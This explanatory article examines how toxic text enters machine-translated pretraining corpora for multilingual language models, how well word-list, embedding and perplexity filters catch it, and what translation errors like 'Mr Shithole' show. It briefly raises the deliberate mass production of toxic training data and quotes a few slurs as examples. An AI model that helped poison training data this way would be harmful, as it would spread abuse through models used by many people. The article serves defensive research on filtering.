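# Toxic text in synthetic training data for multilingual language models: how it arises, how it could be mass-produced, and how well it can be filtered

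## What is the risk, and what does one need to know to follow it?

A language model learns a language from a pretraining corpus, the large body of text it is first trained on. English has plenty of such text, but most languages have little, so developers increasingly make up the shortfall with synthetic data, which is training text that a machine has translated or written. Some of that text may be abusive or obscene, and a model trained on it may produce similar text.

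In *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) trained small language models on machine-translated English, Hindi and Gujarati text, which they released with the study. They took care to remove toxic content, but warned in their ethics statement that "accidental occurrences may exist" and that models trained on the data could therefore generate toxic text. They also warned that people could create toxic data deliberately. Because synthetic data had proved useful for training, they wrote, "it should be possible to mass produce synthetic toxic data in various languages", which would result in models that generate toxic content in those languages. They added that the problem opens up research on how to detect and filter such content.

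The two parts of the warning need different evidence. Accidental toxicity is a matter of quality control, and anyone with the corpus and a good enough detector could estimate how much there is. Mass production is a prediction about what a malicious developer could do. Doshi and colleagues did not test it but inferred it from their results on ordinary text. The inference is reasonable because the training procedure does not treat toxic text differently from ordinary text.

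### Why developers turn to synthetic data

Developers turn to synthetic training data because many languages have too little web text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) compares two collections of web text from the company Hugging Face: FineWeb, with over 14 trillion English words, and FineWeb2, its multilingual counterpart, with 11.17 billion Hindi words. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues) gives FineWeb's size as 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. English text usually has more tokens than words, so the 14 trillion may be a count of tokens, or it may describe a later release. Either way, there is around a thousand times as much English text as Hindi.

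Hindi also has more text available than most languages. The FineWeb2 dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025, *FineWeb2*). In 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations, over half the documents come from sites that carry the Bible or Wikipedia.

Developers make synthetic text either by translating existing documents or by having a model write new ones. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing 182 times as much Maltese as the largest comparable collection of native text. For BhashaKritika, a corpus in ten Indian languages that also contains translations, models wrote new documents based on a document, a topic or a persona.

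There is now far more synthetic training text than people can read. The corpus built by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat holds about 2.83 trillion tokens in 2.44 billion documents, all translated from English. If one document in ten thousand contained something toxic (an invented rate, to show the scale), the corpus would have 244,000 such documents.

Researchers call a language with little digital text low-resource. The usual cut-off comes from *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB, 2022), the paper on Meta's translation project covering 200 languages. It counts a language as low-resource if it has no more than a million public sentence pairs with any other language in the project. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which extended Meta's work to 1,600 languages, kept that cut-off because translation quality changes visibly around it. It also added finer categories, in which a language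 with between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs is "extremely low resource" and only one with more than 50 million is high-resource. These definitions count translated pairs, so they are a poor guide to how much ordinary text a language has. Tswana, for instance, has too many pairs to count as low-resource under the NLLB definition.

Translationese means the traits that distinguish translated text from text first written in the language, and researchers now use the word for machine-translated training text itself. Idahl and colleagues point out that the names, places and idioms of an English source still reflect an English outlook after translation. One would expect the same of its toxic content, so a Maltese corpus made from English web pages should reflect the prejudices of the English-speaking web more than those of Malta.

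Back-translation is an older use of synthetic text, for training translation systems rather than general language models. To train an English-to-Samoan system, developers machine-translate human-written Samoan sentences into English, then train the system to produce the original Samoan from that English. The NLLB team did this with a neural system for 261 translation directions.

### What counts as toxic

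Alastruey and colleagues define toxicity as profanity, or language that may incite hate, violence or abuse against a person or a group, such as a religion, race or gender. Other definitions are wider. The NLLB team's lists of toxic words also include pornographic terms and the names of body parts associated with sex, so an encyclopaedia article on anatomy can contain several "toxic items" without being hostile to anyone.

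Whether a word is an insult can depend on context and culture. In English, calling a man an owl suggests that he is wise or stays up late. In Hindi, the word for owl, *ullu*, is also commonly used to call someone a fool. A program that only matches words cannot distinguish the two Hindi uses, and a list of rude words translated from English would probably not include "owl" at all. *No Language Left Behind* notes that animal names are often used to disguise insults. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) adds that some expressions that one community has reclaimed, or that belong to its dialect, give offence elsewhere. It also separates open abuse from sarcasm and condescension, which are harder for human annotators to label and for programs to detect.

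No corpus, then, has a single true number of toxic sentences. Any percentage depends on a definition and on the people who applied it.

### Three origins of toxic text

**Toxicity in the source.** If a forum post calls a referee an idiot, a faithful Hindi translation does too. The NLLB team considers this correct, because a translation system should render what its user gives it. Someone assembling a pretraining corpus may still want to remove the sentence. The NLLB team's rule was to act only on toxicity that the translator adds, but they made one exception, for back-translated data, because web-crawled text contains so much pornographic and toxic material. The obvious remedy for source toxicity is to clean the documents before translating them, which also lets one good English detector serve every target language.

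**Added toxicity** occurs when a translation system turns clean source text into toxic text. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) distinguish two mechanisms: mistranslation, in which the system translates a harmless word as a toxic one, and hallucination, in which it produces output that corresponds to nothing in the source. The NLLB paper gives an example of hallucination from Wolof, a West African language, in which a sentence about biological clocks was translated into English as a remark about "self-absorbed idiots". Cleaning the source doesn't prevent added toxicity, so the output has to be checked in the target language, where detectors are usually weaker.

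A translation can also contain fewer toxic items than its source, which Alastruey and colleagues call deleted toxicity. A sentence pair has a toxicity imbalance when one side contains more toxic items than the other. Imbalanced pairs matter most in the training data of a translation system, because the system can learn from them to put toxic words where none belong. Neither term applies to text that a model composes from scratch, because there is no source sentence to compare it with.

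Someone can deliberately produce toxic training data by choosing toxic text, or having a model write it, and multiplying it with the ordinary methods of synthetic data. The filters that careful developers use don't prevent this, because the person running the pipeline can leave them out. Protection has to come from whoever later encounters the text or the resulting model.

A toxic sentence in Hindi looks the same whether it came from the original author, the translation system or a saboteur. A detector can find the sentence, but tracing its source requires records. Idahl and colleagues keep an identifier that links each translated document to its English original, as do NVIDIA and AI4Bharat. An auditor can use it to at least separate toxicity inherited from the original from toxicity added later.

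### How detectors work and how to read their scores

The simplest tool is a word-list detector, which flags a sentence if it contains an entry from a list of toxic words. ETOX, also from Meta, does this for 200 languages. In the version that Costa-jussà and colleagues describe, an entry counts only if it has a space, punctuation or an end of the sentence on each side, so the detector ignores a short rude word inside a longer innocent one. Anyone can see why the detector flagged a sentence, which is an advantage over more elaborate methods.

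Other detectors work from a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. The detector of Alastruey and colleagues turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers and passes them to a small classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to separate toxic sentences from clean ones. In principle, a classifier trained on insults only in English and Spanish can then recognise an insult in a language with no labelled examples.

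Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, also turns up often in the filtering of synthetic text. For a document $W$ of $N$ words, Doshi and colleagues compute it as

$$PPL(W) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right\}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after seeing the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity means predictable text, and garbled translations tend to score high. But perplexity measures predictability and not decency, and a fluent insult can be very predictable.

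To judge a toxicity detector, researchers run it on sentences that people have already labelled. Suppose there are 100 of them, 10 toxic and 90 clean, and the detector flags 12:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Clean | 6 | 84 | 90 |

Recall is the share of toxic sentences that the detector flags, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are toxic, here 6 of 12, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of clean sentences that the detector flags, here 6 of 90, or about 6.7%.

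Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly when toxic text is rare. If the same detector runs on 100,000 sentences of which only 100 are toxic, it catches 60 of those and also flags 6,660 of the 99,900 clean ones. Recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, but precision drops from 50% to less than 1%. A developer who deletes everything the detector flags removes 111 clean sentences for each toxic one.

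A stricter rule for flagging text raises precision but lowers recall. The NLLB team tried their English word list on a public set of online comments, of which 13.8% were toxic. When one listed item was enough to flag a comment, recall was 71.4% and precision 62.8%. When they required two, precision rose to 88.1%, but recall fell to 19.7%. A developer who wants the cleanest possible corpus will accept the one-item rule's false alarms, while one who has very little text in the language may need to keep the clean text that those false alarms would remove.

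Many detectors give each sentence a score, and the user picks the threshold above which a sentence counts as toxic. ROC AUC (the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve) measures such a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random clean one. The 10 toxic and 90 clean sentences make 900 possible pairs. If the toxic sentence has the higher score in 774 of them, the ROC AUC is 774/900, or 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because ROC AUC measures only how well a detector ranks sentences, a detector with a good value can still have poor recall at the threshold a developer chooses. Alastruey and colleagues suggest tuning the threshold to the use, possibly language by language, which requires labelled sentences in each language.

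## Can a model learn from machine-translated text, and what did the study behind the warning check?

Doshi and colleagues had good reason to think that someone could mass-produce toxic training text, because models trained on their own translated text did nearly as well as models trained on ordinary web text. They filtered for toxic text before translating but not afterwards, so some could also have entered the corpus by accident.

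### From web pages to training text

To collect web addresses, they combined strings of two to six words from existing text into search queries and added a manually compiled list of sources to the results. They left out links to social media and addresses that contained offensive text, which probably excluded some pornographic sites. They then crawled the remaining pages, removed HTML tags and emoticons, and discarded text in languages they did not want.

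Doshi and colleagues then filtered for toxicity by removing documents that contained offensive words or phrases from their extended version of the NLLB word lists. For 17 languages, they also used a version of the list in Latin letters. This was sensible because people often type Hindi in Latin letters, and a list in Hindi's own script misses insults typed that way.

They describe filtering the pages first, then merging them with Wikipedia and with OSCAR and mC4, two large public collections of web text, and finally removing duplicate paragraphs. If they worked in that order, they never ran their word filter on the text from Wikipedia, OSCAR and mC4, which had only whatever filtering its own compilers had applied.

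Doshi and colleagues crawled mainly for the 14 languages with the least text, and their crawler skipped pages with a considerable amount of English. The English and Hindi documents they later translated therefore probably came largely from the merged collections. They don't give the shares, so this is a guess.

The result was IndicMonoDoc, a corpus with 12 billion tokens of English and 27.5 billion in 22 Indian languages. Doshi and colleagues call this text "clean", meaning that it comes from the web and not from a translation system, so it can still contain abuse.

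They used IndicTrans2, an open translation system for Indian languages with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They translated 5 billion tokens of English into Hindi and Gujarati. To test the other direction, they also translated 5 billion tokens of Hindi and 900 million of Gujarati into English.

IndicTrans2 accepts at most 256 tokens, so the researchers split each document into sentences, translated each one separately and joined the results. The system therefore had no access to the surrounding text, which it sometimes needs to choose an inoffensive word. For example, if one English sentence mentions that a man works at night and the next calls him an owl, a literal Hindi translation of the second calls him a fool.

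Doshi and colleagues filtered the translated documents for fluency, using perplexity scores from a small language model. They describe no toxicity check at this stage. They list as a limitation that they had not verified the synthetic data by hand, so "there may be some toxic content or bad documents" despite the fluency filter. They left this to future work.

### How much the models learned

Doshi and colleagues trained models with 28 million and 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The larger model has as many layers as the basic version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Both are tiny even by the standards of 2024.

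After pretraining, they trained each model further on labelled examples of particular tasks and then tested it. The understanding tasks included classifying news articles, judging whether a review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These are the average scores, out of 100:

| Training text | Parameters | Clean | Synthetic, unfiltered | Synthetic, filtered | Filtered, plus 10% clean |
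|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, translated from English | 85 million | 77.60 | 74.26 | 76.63 | 77.52 |
| Gujarati, translated from English | 28 million | 79.95 | 77.65 | 79.55 | 80.23 |
| English, translated from Hindi | 85 million | 76.87 | 71.84 | 74.60 | 75.83 |
| English, translated from Hindi | 28 million | 70.93 | 67.04 | 68.58 | 70.25 |
| English, translated from Gujarati | 28 million | 70.93 | 59.08 | 60.47 | 62.32 |

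In Hindi, the model trained on unfiltered translations scored 3.34 points lower than the one trained on clean text. The perplexity filter recovered about 70% of that loss, and a little extra training on clean text recovered nearly all the rest. In Gujarati, the final model scored higher than the one trained on clean text, but by only 0.28 points and on an average of two tasks.

The last column makes synthetic data look slightly better than it should, because Doshi and colleagues added the 10% of clean text on top of the normal amount of training and did not give the clean model a similar extra round. The filtered column is the fairer comparison. There, synthetic text still scores below clean text in every row, though by less than 2.5 points in all but the last.

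The filter also helped less with writing tasks than with understanding tasks. On writing tasks such as composing headlines and summaries, the researchers scored models by how much their output overlapped with a human-written answer. The Hindi model scored 32.04 when trained on clean text, 31.14 on unfiltered translations and 31.13 on filtered ones, so filtering made no difference on average. In Gujarati, filtering raised the score from 14.39 to 15.33, compared with 15.54 for clean text.

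English translated from Gujarati is the clear failure. Even after filtering, the model trained on it scored more than ten points below the one trained on clean English. About half of that gap comes from one of the nine tasks, rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, where the score fell from 73.48 to 26.16.

Doshi and colleagues suggest that Hindi web text may translate better into English because it contains a lot of English, or that IndicTrans2 may translate Gujarati less well. There was also less Gujarati text to choose from. The source text had 900 million tokens and the training budget was about a billion tokens, so the researchers probably couldn't discard many bad translations.

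In *Training Models on Dialects of Translationese*, a later study of the same problem, Kunz (2026) trained small English models on text translated from different languages. What the models learned depended on how varied the translations' vocabulary was and how similar the source language's grammar was to that of English. Grammar is unlikely to explain much of the difference between Hindi and Gujarati, which are closely related and both usually put the verb at the end. Translation quality seems a more likely explanation. That would be a problem for languages that translation systems handle poorly, because these often need synthetic text most.

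Doshi and colleagues also trained bilingual models on English and Hindi. The average English score was 75.88 with clean text in both languages. When they replaced the Hindi half with filtered translations, the score was 76.31 or 76.40, depending on whether the Hindi documents were translations of the same English ones used in training. This is encouraging for developers who have good text in one language and only translations in another. But a developer who tests a model only in English may learn nothing about the quality of the other half of the training data.

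None of these experiments shows whether the results hold for models that people would use. Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) partly answered this in *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese*, the later conference version of the study. They continued training two existing models, Gemma-2B (2 billion parameters) and Llama-3-8B (8 billion), and again found synthetic text competitive with clean text. But this is an easier test than training from scratch, because both models had already been trained on a great deal of real text.

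### Why a fluency filter lets insults through

The fluency filter was the only automatic check that Doshi and colleagues describe for the translated documents. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on clean text in the target language, then used it to compute the perplexity of each translated document, counting only tokens 11 to 1,024, or to the end of shorter documents. They skipped the first ten tokens because a model can hardly predict how an unfamiliar document will begin. They stopped at 1,024 because a model this small becomes unreliable on longer text.

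To work out a perplexity by hand, multiply the probabilities that the model gave to the words, take the root that matches the number of words, and divide one by the result. Here are two five-word sentences with invented probabilities, ignoring the rule about the first ten tokens:

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are such an idiot | 0.1, 0.4, 0.05, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.0001 | 6.3 |
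| Today please umbrella to carry | 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.0000000001 | 100 |

The insult is an ordinary English sentence, and its last word is easy to predict after "You are such an". The advice about the umbrella is harmless, but its word order is wrong for English, as it might be in a bad translation from Hindi. A filter that removes everything with a perplexity above 50 keeps the insult and deletes the advice.

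Scoring whole documents makes the filter even less sensitive to insults. Suppose a document of 1,024 tokens has a perplexity of 20, and an unexpected insult replaces five of its scored tokens. Even if those five tokens alone have a perplexity of 1,000, the document's perplexity rises only to about 20.4, because the other 1,009 scored tokens outweigh them. An insult after the 1,024th token doesn't affect the score.

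Another problem is that Doshi and colleagues set the threshold to leave enough documents to train the model, rather than to meet a standard of quality. For the larger Hindi model, they had translated 5 billion English tokens and needed about 2.4 billion, so they could discard roughly half, allowing for some change in length during translation. A project with less text to spare would have to keep worse documents under the same rule.

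A perplexity filter can still remove some toxic text by chance. When it discards a translation that has broken down into a jumble of unrelated words, it also discards any obscenities in it. A model trained on text with toxic documents removed should also assign somewhat lower probability to toxic words than a model trained on the raw web would. But the "clean" text here probably included a lot that had not been through the word filter, and the effect of a single toxic sentence on a long document's perplexity would be too small to matter.

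The filter was meant to find good translations, and the scores in Hindi and Gujarati suggest that it did so reasonably well. But it provides almost no evidence about how much toxic text was left, and Doshi and colleagues did not measure that directly, either in the corpus or in what their models wrote.

### The same approach at a larger scale

The strongest evidence that translated text can support a more serious model comes from *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took a random sample of 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that a program had rated as educational, and translated the whole sample into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. The translations and the English originals form TransWebEdu, a corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens.

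That total makes the corpus sound more varied than it is, because it counts the same documents ten times. The same content takes up 311 billion tokens in Arabic and 115 billion in English, mainly because the program that divided the text into tokens breaks Arabic into smaller pieces.

Like Doshi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues translated one sentence at a time and then put the documents back together. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's NLLB-200. The first version of their paper explains that they chose a small translation system to explore how far translation quality could drop before it hurt the language model. They also had the system pick one word at a time without comparing alternative versions of the sentence, which is faster but can give worse translations.

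Translation took much less computing than training the language model. By their figures, each language took no more than 168 hours on a graphics processor, or at most about 1,500 hours for all nine, while training took 8,366 hours.

That model, TransWebLLM, has 1.3 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the larger model of Doshi and colleagues. It learned from about 1.5 trillion tokens of TransWebEdu and nothing else. Wang and colleagues compared it with models of similar size on tests of language understanding and everyday reasoning. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

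| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Nine non-English languages | Swahili | Welsh | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 1.5 trillion | 43.86 | 43.76 | 38.52 | 56.32 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 42.69 | 38.55 | 31.90 | 58.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 40.55 | 37.76 | 31.55 | 58.12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 42.81 | 37.72 | 31.93 | 63.94 |
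| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 45.47 | 38.56 | 32.32 | 64.90 |

TransWebLLM did better outside English than all of these except Qwen3, which is larger and learned from 24 times as many tokens. TransWebLLM's advantage was greatest in the languages with the least real text. In Welsh, the other four models scored roughly what guessing would produce, so these alternatives to a model trained on translations hardly worked. TransWebLLM also beat BritLLM, a 3-billion-parameter model built for the languages of Britain, which scored 37.26.

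Translation quality seems to have mattered surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, French, German and Spanish, using translations by Mistral-7B, a general language model that translated longer passages at once. The resulting model averaged 46.47, compared with 46.57 for the one trained on NLLB translations. This is good news for anyone on a small budget, but it also suggests that such tests would not reveal a few thousand toxic mistranslations among billions of sentences, since replacing the whole translation system changed the average by only a tenth of a point.

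TransWebLLM also had clear weaknesses. It scored 65.13 on tests of French grammar and vocabulary, while EuroLLM, a model trained on real European text, scored 79.41. Doshi and colleagues had found a similar weakness in English, where their models trained on translations did comparatively badly at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On two-choice questions that native speakers had written about Indonesian life, TransWebLLM got 48.84% right, no better than chance.

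The result was similar on four-choice exam questions about school and university subjects, where the model scored 25.67% and guessing would score 25%. Translation is probably not the main reason for the low score, since Llama 3.2 scored only 28.02%. But Qwen3 scored 51.57%, so a model of about this size can do much better.

Wang and colleagues then continued the training with a mixture that included about 40 billion tokens of ordinary web text in the ten languages, less than 3% of the total. The French score rose to 74.79 and the Indonesian one to 57.61, so a small amount of real text evidently helps a lot. A later round that added exam-style questions, computer code and instructions brought the average for the nine non-English languages to 45.54, just above Qwen3's. The researchers don't know whether the benefits of translated text would persist in much larger models, such as those with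 70 billion parameters or more.

They describe no toxicity check on the English source or the translations. Choosing educational pages presumably removed much of the abuse found elsewhere on the web, so the source was probably safer than the general web text that Doshi and colleagues used. But that choice can't have removed anything the translation system added. The real web text that improved the model's French and Indonesian may also have contained toxic material. For five languages, Wang and colleagues selected web text with general quality rules and removed near-duplicates. For Arabic, Russian and Indonesian they took random samples of mC4, and for Swahili and Welsh they used everything in the collections they had chosen.

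The weakness in local culture also affects filtering. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) also studied models pretrained on machine-translated text. They found that tasks requiring cultural nuance need more exposure to native text, giving toxicity detection as an example. A developer who has little besides translations in a language can therefore train a useful general model, but should not expect it to be good at finding toxic text in its own training data.

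## How does a translation system add toxicity that was not in the source?

Neither Doshi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe checking their translations for toxicity, so most of the toxicity the translation system added would have stayed in the training text. The amount depends on how often translation systems turn harmless sentences into toxic ones. They seem to do this very rarely on ordinary formal text, but much more often with some words and languages than with others.

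### A wrong word or an extra one

Costa-jussà and colleagues give an example of each of the two mechanisms, mistranslation and hallucination. In the mistranslation example, Meta's NLLB system translated "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into Catalan and used *malparit*, which means "bastard", instead of the word for "gangly". The rest of the sentence is correct.

In the second, "I love being chubby" became *J'adore être une grosse chatte* in French. *Grosse*, meaning fat or big, is a reasonable translation of "chubby". But *chatte*, which means a female cat and is also a vulgar word for the female genitals, is a hallucination, because nothing in the English sentence corresponds to it.

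Some mistranslations roughly preserve the meaning but get the tone badly wrong. For example, the system sometimes translated "queer" into Spanish and Catalan as *marica*, a much more offensive word for the same group of people.

When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar in January 2020, Facebook's automatic translation from Burmese to English repeatedly turned his name into "Mr Shithole" in a statement on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's leader. Facebook said that its system did not have Xi's name in its Burmese database and had guessed, according to a Reuters report published by The Wire as *Facebook Says Technical Error Caused Vulgar Translation of Chinese Leader's Name*. Similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi" gave the same result. Google's translator did not make the mistake.

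In a comment on Language Log's *President Shithole*, the linguist Julian Wheatley explained that the Burmese spelling of the name sounds like a string of words for excrement and the anus, though he still found the error "a bit far-fetched". If this explanation is right, the error was a mistranslation, and such errors can recur wherever the same name or word appears. A corpus of translated Burmese news from that week could have contained the insult hundreds of times.

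The same Reuters report describes the opposite error. Facebook's system had earlier translated a Burmese post that advocated killing Muslims as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The translation deleted the toxicity, so anyone who checked only the English would have found nothing wrong.

A translation system can add toxicity without adding a rude word. In October 2023, Instagram's translation feature inserted "terrorists" into the English version of a profile that contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". The BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* reported that Meta apologised and fixed the problem but did not explain the cause. Two researchers interviewed for 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* suspected that the system had learned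 the association from hostile text on the web. A list of obscenities would probably miss an addition like this, because most uses of "terrorist" are not toxic.

### How often it happens

To count such errors, Costa-jussà and colleagues used HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences about people. A program built most of them by combining a template, a noun and one of nearly 600 descriptions, as in "I am a disabled parent". The descriptions cover 13 characteristics, including ability, race and gender. The researchers translated every sentence into 164 languages with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, then searched each translation for terms on the word list for its language.

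Between 0% and 5% of the translations contained a listed word, depending on the language. The mean was 0.36%, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. Six languages were above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin.

The upper limit is 5% because Costa-jussà and colleagues removed any language with a higher rate, which they blamed on faulty word lists. They also left out 27 languages in which their program could not reliably separate words. These include Hindi and Gujarati, the two languages into which Doshi and colleagues translated their English text, so the study has no figures for either.

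Some kinds of description caused many more errors than others. The error rate was 1.5% for sexual orientation, 0.7% for gender and sex, and 0.4% for ability. It was highest, at 3.0%, for a handful of supposed nonsense words such as "blicket" and "coodle". Such words have no correct translation, and any guess may happen to be toxic, as with Xi's name in Burmese.

One of these words, "doff", resembles *dof*, South African slang for "stupid". The 3.3-billion-parameter system often translated "doff" into something toxic, but a 600-million-parameter version did not. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that the larger system may be better at guessing what misspelled slang means. Overall, greater size reduced added toxicity only slightly, from a mean of 0.38% to 0.36%.

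The template also affected how often translations were toxic. Some of the templates most likely to produce a toxic translation were already hostile, such as "I hate [a group]." Many people would call these sentences toxic, but none of the English sentences contained words from the English list, so the researchers counted every toxic word in a translation as added. Hostility in the source can't be the whole explanation, because "I think [a group] are the best" was also among the three templates most likely to produce a toxic translation.

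Costa-jussà and colleagues also matched each toxic word to the English word that had most influenced it. That English word was part of the description in 75.6% of the toxic sentences, part of the template in 17.4%, and the noun in 7.0%. In Yoruba and Luo, however, most of the toxic words corresponded to the template, and almost always to the word "worst". The high rates in these two languages may therefore come largely from one word that the system translates too rudely, or from one doubtful entry in each word list.

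Because errors repeat in this way, there are far fewer independent tests than sentences. Each description appears in about 780 sentences on average. "Queer" produced a similar toxic mistranslation in 374 sentences in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan. The rate of added toxicity would be much lower in a corpus that rarely uses the words that trigger these errors, and could be higher in one that uses them often.

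Formal text is a much easier test. The test portion of FLORES-200, a standard dataset drawn from Wikimedia sites, has about a thousand sentences. Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers check the flagged translations of these sentences in eight languages (counting the two written forms of Chinese separately). The speakers confirmed only five cases of toxicity, four in Kinyarwanda and one in simplified Chinese, compared with 13,375 for the HolisticBias sentences in the same languages.

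Those totals exaggerate the difference, because HolisticBias has over 460 times as many sentences. At the HolisticBias rate, the FLORES-200 translations would contain nearly 30 confirmed cases. The actual five are about a sixth of that, and roughly 0.06% of the sentences. At that rate, a corpus of a billion translated sentences would still contain about 600,000 with added toxicity. This estimate is very rough because it is based on five sentences, and most web text is less formal than FLORES-200 and has fewer remarks about people's identity than HolisticBias.

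### How to tell a mistranslation from a hallucination

A translation system of this kind writes one token at a time, drawing on both the source sentence and the translation it has written so far. If it relies too much on the latter, it may produce plausible text unrelated to the source. The system relied less on the English source when it wrote *chatte* in the French example than when it wrote *malparit* in the Catalan one.

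Costa-jussà and colleagues measured this with a method called ALTI+, which traces how much each input contributed to each output token. Adding up the contributions of all the source tokens gives the source contribution. For output token $t$ and a source sentence of $|S|$ tokens, it is

$$c_t = \sum_{s=1}^{|S|} r_{t,s}$$

where $r_{t,s}$ is the share contributed by source token $s$. If three source tokens contributed 20%, 10% and 5%, for example, the source contribution would be 35%, and the remaining 65% would come from the translation so far.

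The researchers treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign that a word was much more likely to be a hallucination. Of the toxic words that corresponded to the description in the English sentence, 45.6% had a source contribution above 40%. The researchers concluded that many toxic translations are probably mistranslations and that others may be hallucinations.

A low source contribution does not show that the other 54.4% were hallucinations. The average source contribution for all words, toxic or not, was 39.0%, which is below the threshold. Even among harmless words that corresponded to the description, 45.2% were below it.

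The difference between 54.4% and 45.2% suggests that toxic words depend somewhat less on the source. The median source contribution differed significantly between toxic and harmless translations in 84% of the languages that had any toxicity. But with hundreds of thousands of sentences, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and Costa-jussà and colleagues write that hallucination "may play some small role". The examples show that both mechanisms exist, but the measurements don't show how much toxicity each one causes.

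The researchers also looked at how stable the translations were. HolisticBias puts the same description next to 30 different nouns, so a reliable system should translate "gangly" in much the same way each time. They measured the variation with the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random draws from the list of translations give different words:

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the 30 sentences in which the system used word $k$. If the system always uses the same word, $G$ is 0. If it uses a masculine form in half the sentences and a feminine form in the other half, $G$ is 0.5. $G$ can exceed 0.9 only if the system uses at least 11 different words, which is more variation than grammar would normally require.

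Translations with both a source contribution below 40% and a Gini impurity above 0.9 made up 11.0% of all translations but 22.3% of the toxic ones. The result was almost the same in 20 languages that the researchers had set aside to check it.

This rule would be a very poor filter. Among 100,000 translations, about 300 would have a toxic word in place of the description. The rule would flag 11,000 sentences but catch only about 67 of the 300 and miss the rest. Costa-jussà and colleagues say they intended the rule to help explain toxicity, not to detect it.

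### Insults copied from the training data

Better evidence about hallucination comes from Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*. They studied M2M-100, an earlier family of translation systems for 100 languages, trained on 7.5 billion sentences from the web. They used it to translate Wikipedia text both ways between English and 32 other languages, a total of 64 translation directions.

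Their test for hallucination was much stricter than the 40% threshold. They also used ALTI+, but set the cut-off so low that only 0.02% of translations between well-resourced languages fell below it. They then discarded any candidate that other measures of translation quality rated highly. They used a separate test to detect translations that repeated the same phrase over and over.

Using the NLLB word lists, they found that toxic hallucinations occurred mainly in translations out of English and almost exclusively in low-resource languages. In Tamil, more than one in eight hallucinations contained toxic text. That figure may be less reliable than it looks, since Costa-jussà and colleagues left Tamil out because their program could not separate its words properly.

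Different models in the family produced the same toxic hallucinations in response to several unrelated English sentences, and larger models didn't necessarily do so less often. Guerreiro and colleagues searched the web collections from which the M2M-100 training data came and found translations that matched the toxic hallucinations exactly. Presumably an automatic process had paired some English sentences with unrelated toxic ones, and the models had memorised the toxic text.

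SMaLL100, a smaller system trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model, in turn reproduced that model's toxic hallucinations. A language model trained on SMaLL100's translations could learn them too. A few bad sentence pairs in a translation system's training data can therefore put toxic text in many places in a synthetic corpus, as translations of unrelated source documents.

Translating a suspicious sentence again with a related system may not help. When Guerreiro and colleagues tried this within the M2M-100 family, the new translation often failed to correct hallucinations detached from the source. Systems outside the family, particularly NLLB, improved the translations much more.

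General language models make different mistakes. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in March 2023, it sometimes answered in the wrong language, added text or declined to translate. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva, 2026) describes language models that add explanations, or coherent and relevant sentences that the source does not contain. A translation company's automatic quality checks missed some of these additions, and an insult in a fluent extra sentence could get through in the same way.

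It is also hard to predict which source sentences will cause a hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) found 2,178 English sentences that caused a language model to hallucinate when it translated them into Chinese. Only 5 to 19 of those sentences caused hallucinations in each of the other target languages. A developer therefore can't compile one list of English sentences to remove for every target language.

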